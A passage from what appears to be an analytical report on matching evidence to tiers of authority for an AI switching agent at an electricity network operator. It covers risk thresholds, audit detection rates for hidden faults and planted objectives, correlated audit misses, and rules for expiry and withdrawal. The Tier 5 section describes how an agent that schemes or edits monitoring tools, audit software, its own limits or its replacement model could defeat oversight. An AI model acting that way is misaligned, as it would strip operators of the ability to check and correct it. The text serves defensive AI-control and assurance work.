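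METR contradicted Anthropic in both May and November, which is some evidence that it judges independently. SE Gyges wrote in September, before the second of these reviews. The objection about authority still stands, because a reviewer that needs the developer's permission to see evidence can lose access after an unwelcome finding. Even Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review Anthropic left unredacted, worked under terms that let the company veto publication.

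The manager may be able to get more access to the developer's evidence than the public has. A developer that won't publish its evidence might show it to a reviewer whom the operator chooses and pays, under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could then tell the manager which claims about the agent depend on the unpublished evidence and whether it supports them. If the developer refuses, the manager should enter the claim in the register as one that nobody outside the company has checked. If the decision depends on that claim, the agent should not get the extra authority.

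## Matching evidence to each level of authority

Even if every claim in the agent's safety case survives review, the manager still has to decide which tier the evidence is good enough for. Other industries often settle this with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI developers did not appear to have such limits when *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared them with other industries. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they still mostly use capability thresholds, which don't specify how much risk may remain. A network operator can do better because it can roughly estimate the cost of what its agent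 might break.

### From a tolerated loss to an acceptable chance of a fault

The manager can work out how much evidence to ask for in four steps:

1. Estimate the loss if the agent has a hidden fault and the fault acts.
2. Decide how much expected loss to tolerate while the authority lasts.
3. Divide the tolerated loss by the possible loss. The result is the highest acceptable chance that the agent has such a fault.
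4. Ask what evidence would bring the chance of a fault below that limit.

The division relies on an identity that Rushby (2014) uses in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* to explain how certification works. The probability that software fails is the probability that it contains a fault, multiplied by the probability that the fault, if present, causes a failure. The procedure cautiously sets the second probability to 1, which assumes that any fault will act before the authority expires. If the manager had good reason to think that only one fault in five would act in that time, the limit would be five times as high.

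Here is the calculation for the network operator's agent. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What a hidden fault might do | Overload and damage equipment by rerouting power badly | Set off a regional blackout by disconnecting the wrong customers |
| Loss if it acts | £200,000 | £100 million |
| Tolerated expected loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Highest acceptable chance of a fault | 5% | 0.01% |

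The loss has to include damage from every copy of the agent. If the same model reroutes power in fifty districts, one fault could affect all of them during the same storm and cost £10 million. The Tier 3 limit would then be 0.1 per cent, unless the operator also accepted fifty times the expected loss.

£10,000 is not an obvious figure to tolerate either. At the RobotCorp draft's limit of 1 in 10,000, a possible loss of $10 million is an expected loss of only $1,000.

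The risk of death needs a separate limit that applies whatever the financial loss. If a Tier 4 fault would probably kill someone within a year, a 0.01 per cent chance of the fault is at the level the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable. To be "broadly acceptable", the risk would have to be a hundred times lower.

### What a clean audit adds

Suppose the agent's record under supervision, together with what the developer knows about its training, leaves a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault. This just meets the Tier 3 limit, with no margin for error. The manager therefore commissions an audit that catches 75 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of sound agents. (These figures are assumptions too.)

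The audit can come back clean in two ways. The agent may be faulty and the audit may miss the fault, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.25. Or the agent may be sound and the audit may raise no false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is the first as a share of both:

(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.4%

The agent is now well within the limit for Tier 3, but the chance of a fault is still more than 140 times the limit for Tier 4.

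The 75 per cent comes from the 2025 auditing game, in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are far too few to establish a rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 19 to 99 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues measured detection rates on AuditBench over many more attempts, and most of those rates are lower. The table shows how much evidence a clean audit would provide at each rate, still assuming 10 per cent false alarms.

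| Share of faults caught | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% | AuditBench, chat only | 3.6% |
| 58.0% | AuditBench, best tool on all models | 2.4% |
| 75% | Three teams out of four | 1.4% |
| 86.6% | AuditBench, best tool on the easiest group of models | 0.8% |
| 99.83% | What Tier 4 would require | 0.01% |

To get the last row, call the miss rate *m* and set the chance of a fault after a clean audit to 0.01 per cent:

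0.05*m* / (0.05*m* + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.0001

This gives *m* ≈ 0.0017, or 0.17 per cent. By the rule of three, the auditors could show a miss rate this low by catching about 1,750 planted faults without missing one.

The developer would need 1,750 usable models, about thirty times as many as AuditBench has. It would have to build more than that, because some attempts to plant a fault fail. At the pass rate of 7 in 13 from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, it would have to build about 3,250.

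The planted faults would also have to be representative of those that might really occur, and researchers rarely check even the basics. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that planted behaviours in models. All reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Nobody is likely to run a convincing test with 1,750 faults soon, so an audit alone can't justify Tier 4 authority with a possible loss of £100 million.

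An alarm from the same audit would raise the chance of a fault from 5 to about 28 per cent, so most alarms would be false. Investigating a false alarm can take a lot of work, because it may come with a convincing explanation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines methods that get a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. When these methods missed the planted behaviour, they often produced a confident description of one the model didn't have. The manager should budget for several such investigations before commissioning the audit.

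### Why repeated audits can't simply be multiplied

Audits that use similar tools tend to miss the same faults, so five of them give less assurance than five independent audits. If each audit misses a quarter of faults, five independent audits would all miss the same fault only about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵). Five clean results would then reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.009 per cent, which is within the Tier 4 limit.

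Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers. If they miss faults at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the share of faults both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is what shared blind spots add. If each checker misses 25 per cent of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, 6.25 per cent of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.28, the figure is 11.5 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it is 25 per cent, because the second audit catches nothing the first missed.

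The 0.28 was measured, though on a simpler task. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and trained probes to read the answer from the models' activations. The probes made fewer mistakes than the models' written answers, but their mistakes were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25). So reading a model's internals doesn't automatically provide an independent check.

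Buying the second audit from a different supplier may not help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between probes of one kind fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. In most cases, a more accurate second auditor helps more than one that simply comes from a different supplier.

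Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each tried to work out what a teammate believed. Claude Opus 5.5 got individual beliefs wrong 11 per cent of the time. Three independent observers with that error rate would all have been wrong about 0.15 per cent of the time, but the three copies were all wrong 9 per cent of the time, which made them worth about 1.1 independent observers. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini made more mistakes, but its three copies were worth 1.6.

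*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* starts from the finding that separately developed versions of a program fail together more often than chance would predict, and shows that developing them in different ways makes this less likely. The manager should therefore combine methods that could fail for different reasons, such as an audit of the model, a trial on live outages and a fixed check on every command. The auditors should also report how many planted faults every method missed, since this can't be calculated from the separate miss rates.

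### Reducing the possible loss

The manager can also meet the limit by reducing the possible loss. Suppose the fixed limits from the earlier example, twenty homes and nobody on medical equipment, keep the worst loss to £500,000. The highest acceptable chance of a fault is then 2 per cent, and the 1.4 per cent chance that remained after one clean audit is below that.

This works only if the limits hold. If they fail with probability *q* when the agent has a fault, the loss could still be £100 million, so the manager needs

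1.4% × (£500,000 × (1 − *q*) + £100 million × *q*) ≤ £10,000

which requires *q* to be below about 0.2 per cent. Engineers could show this with about 1,500 varied attempts to get a forbidden command past the limits, without a success. They can run such tests in days, whereas 1,750 planted faults would take years. The attempts should include indirect ones, such as altering the list of customers on medical equipment.

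### What each tier requires

The table lists what the manager should ask for at each tier. Its numbers depend on the assumptions above.

| Tier | Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence | Limits on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controllers catch bad advice before using it | Drafts for live outages; controllers' catch rate on planted errors | None needed | No access to live switches |
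| 2 | An error by the agent rarely gets past the controller | As for Tier 1, with the catch rate on the agent's own errors | None needed | No step runs without approval; interlocks protect crews |
| 3 | The chance of a costly hidden fault is below 5%, and people can undo ordinary mistakes in time | 3,000 live reroutings at Tier 2 without a bad one; timed reversal drills | A clean audit for extra margin; a tested explanation of any surprise | One district; a cap on speed; no customer loses supply |
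| 4 | The chance of a fault is below 2%, and the limits hold whatever the agent does | Drafts for real emergencies; simulated emergencies; 1,500 failed attempts to breach the limits | A clean audit with a measured miss rate; an explanation that predicts choices in new emergencies | At most twenty homes; nobody on medical equipment; limits out of the agent's reach |
| 5 | Even a faulty agent could not corrupt the evidence, the limits or its own withdrawal | None is enough at present | None is enough at present | The agent proposes changes and a person makes them |

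At Tiers 1 and 2, the evidence has to be about the controllers as much as the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests a way to measure whether a checker shares the blind spots of whatever it checks. The operator plants errors from another source among the agent's plans, then compares how often controllers miss those errors and the agent's own. If they miss 10 per cent of the planted errors but 30 per cent of the agent's own, the ratio is 3. If the agent errs in 1 per cent of its plans, 0.3 per cent of its plans would then get past the controllers with an error, rather than the 0.1 per cent that the planted errors alone would suggest.

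Ghanem also recommends that reviewers form a view before they see the machine's recommendation. A controller could mark which switches to open before looking at the agent's plan. This takes too long to do for every plan, but the operator could require it for a random sample. If the agent has a known error rate and a controller never overrules it, the controller isn't reviewing its plans.

At Tier 3, good average performance should not make up for even one dangerous action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document that states what an agent may do and the evidence that it can do so reliably. Nobody may issue the document for an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however well the agent performs on average. Likewise, an agent that reroutes power perfectly 2,999 times and once tries to energise a line with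 a crew on it should stay at Tier 2, even if the interlock blocked the command.

Tier 4 is the first tier at which understanding the model can decide the outcome. An operator with ten emergencies a year can't collect a long record, so it needs reasons to think the agent's choices in those ten predict its choices in the next. A developer provides such a reason if it can predict the agent's choices in invented emergencies correctly, and more accurately than people who have seen only the test record. Without such a reason, the manager can still grant Tier 4 authority if the limits make the possible loss small enough, though those limits will also make the agent less useful.

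### Expiry and withdrawal

The manager should grant authority for a fixed period, because the evidence behind it goes out of date. The periods below are suggestions. For comparison, Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months.

| Tier | Expires after | Withdraw when | Falls back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Controllers start missing planted errors | No use until retraining or repair |
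| 2 | 12 months | Controllers approve steps without reading them | Tier 1 |
| 3 | 6 months | A bad rerouting that nobody predicted; a storm warning; a new model version, tool or permission | Tier 2 |
| 4 | 3 months | Any breach of a limit; a sign of concealment; any trigger for Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| 5 | After one approved change | Always, once a person has made the change | Tier 2 |

Evidence can stop supporting a decision even when the agent hasn't changed. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. In his example, a market crash takes a trading agent outside the conditions under which its owners tested it, so the agent loses some authority until conditions return to normal or someone produces new evidence. Similarly, a switching agent whose safety case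 covers only fair weather loses some authority in a storm.

An agent's authority can also change while its commands wait in a queue. Shajari gives each state of authority a number, and a command carries the number under which the agent got permission. If a command carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the system that would carry it out rejects it. For the network operator, if the agent scheduled a switching step at 2.00 to run at 2.10, and a storm warning changed the agent's authority at 2.05, the step would not run. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, so it needs a trial on a copy of the control system before the operator uses it.

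An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains authority one skill at a time, and each increase requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval. If quality falls, the system removes the authority automatically. *Soei* (2026) similarly proposes that coding agents lose a level of authority if they do worse than before on a repeat of old tests, perhaps after a model upgrade. The operator can use several hundred past outages as tests and rerun them every night.

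But withdrawing authority suddenly can itself be dangerous. If the agent loses authority after the fourth step of a twelve-step plan, a controller inherits a partly switched network and may need several minutes to understand it. Hsu and colleagues identify this kind of handover as the main risk for agents that handle whole tasks and call for help when they are unsure. The operator should decide in advance at which steps the agent can safely stop, and controllers should practise taking over from each of them.

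Withdrawing authority also leaves the agent's earlier work in place. The RobotCorp case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* requires the company to suspend an agent caught scheming and to quarantine everything it has contributed since the last verified version of the code. The company would test this by triggering a real alarm and recording how long the suspension takes and whether the quarantine catches everything. For the same purpose, the network operator needs a list of the agent's open switching plans, changed settings and edited diagrams.

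The same case ties approval to one combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. If any of these is altered, the agent may only propose changes until it passes its tests again. Hsu and colleagues would also void the approval of every agent built on a shared platform if the platform breaks its own safety guarantee. An operator that runs fifty copies of an agent should likewise suspend all fifty when one shows a fault the others could share.

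### Why the calculation fails at Tier 5

The calculation assumes that the agent can't influence the audit. An agent that can edit the monitoring software or the audit tools might be able to, so a faulty agent could pass every time. The miss rate would then be 100 per cent, and the chance of a fault after a clean audit would be

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

which is higher than before the audit. A clean result would count slightly against the agent, because sound agents sometimes set off false alarms and this faulty one never would.

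The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. The RobotCorp case warns that if an agent helps to build several checking tools, the tools may share its blind spots and together catch no more problems than one would. The company therefore doesn't count those tools as independent checks, and it doesn't accept the agent's descriptions of its own work as evidence until somebody confirms them separately. The RobotCorp team admits that only a policy keeps the agent away from the safety case and the review process, so misuse might go undetected.

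The possible loss has no clear limit either. At Tier 4, the manager could reduce it to £500,000 by capping disconnections, but a Tier 5 agent could raise the cap. The expiry date gives little protection if the agent can edit the system that enforces it. If the agent can change the model that will replace it, a fault could also persist after the agent's authority ends. As the possible loss grows, the acceptable chance of a fault shrinks towards zero, and no audit can show that the chance is zero.

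Ghanem reserves decisions of this kind for people regardless of the evidence, including changing an agent's limits, replacing a model and disabling a control. The operator can still get much of the benefit by having the agent study a year of alarms and propose better thresholds, which an engineer would then test and put in place. The operator could also let the agent lower its own disconnection limit but never raise it, provided that a separate system enforces this rule.

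### Objections to the procedure

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are invented. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine a decision and recommend using risk thresholds only to inform it. They also warn that a threshold gives people a reason to produce low estimates. The manager can reduce this temptation by fixing the tolerated loss before seeing the audit and having someone outside the project estimate the possible loss.

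Uncertainty in the inputs matters more when the result is close to the limit. At Tier 3, if the possible loss is £800,000 instead of £200,000, the limit falls from 5 to 1.25 per cent, and a clean audit that leaves 1.4 per cent is no longer enough. At Tier 4, with a possible loss of £100 million, the evidence falls short by a factor of more than 140, so the answer is the same even if one input is wrong by a factor of ten. The manager should try high and low values for each input and rely on the calculation only where the answer doesn't change. Without written numbers, the manager still has to make the same trade-off, but nobody else can check it.

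Caution also has drawbacks. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software, at about $152 per task. Requiring someone to understand those systems fully before they were used would have left the 18 flaws in place for longer. Requiring too many audits can cause similar delays, because if each audit has a 10 per cent false alarm rate, a sound agent has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one of five independent audits.

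The manager can include this cost in the calculation. Suppose Tier 4 authority without tight limits would prevent £300,000 of expected losses from blackouts while it lasts, because the agent reacts faster than a controller. An operator that cared only about the total would accept up to £300,000 of expected loss in return, which raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent. The 1.4 per cent after a clean audit is still too high. But if the version capped at twenty homes would prevent £100,000 of losses and add at most £10,000, each further period of waiting costs about £90,000. Demanding much more evidence for that version would be a mistake, unless the people who might lose their supply get little of the benefit.

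Limiting a system's actions can replace understanding it only where people can list the possible harms and block them without also blocking the work the system is meant to do.

A fairer complaint is that the operator doesn't understand its human controllers either. They get tired, and nobody can inspect their reasoning. Ghanem cites a study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. People also share blind spots, which is why separately developed programs tend to fail together. The manager should therefore run the same calculation for the present staff. If controllers cause £50,000 of damage a year by rerouting power badly, it makes no sense to reject an agent expected to cause £20,000 a year doing the same work.

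The comparison has to use a realistic baseline, such as the controllers' actual record on night shifts as well as quiet afternoons. It also has to account for how many failures could happen at once and how severe they could be. Fifty copies of one agent could all fail in the same storm, whereas fifty controllers rarely make the same mistake on the same evening. The operator also has decades of incident reports showing how bad the controllers' mistakes get, but none for the agent. The operator can start collecting them by giving the agent Tier 3 authority in one district and leaving the other forty-nine to the controllers.
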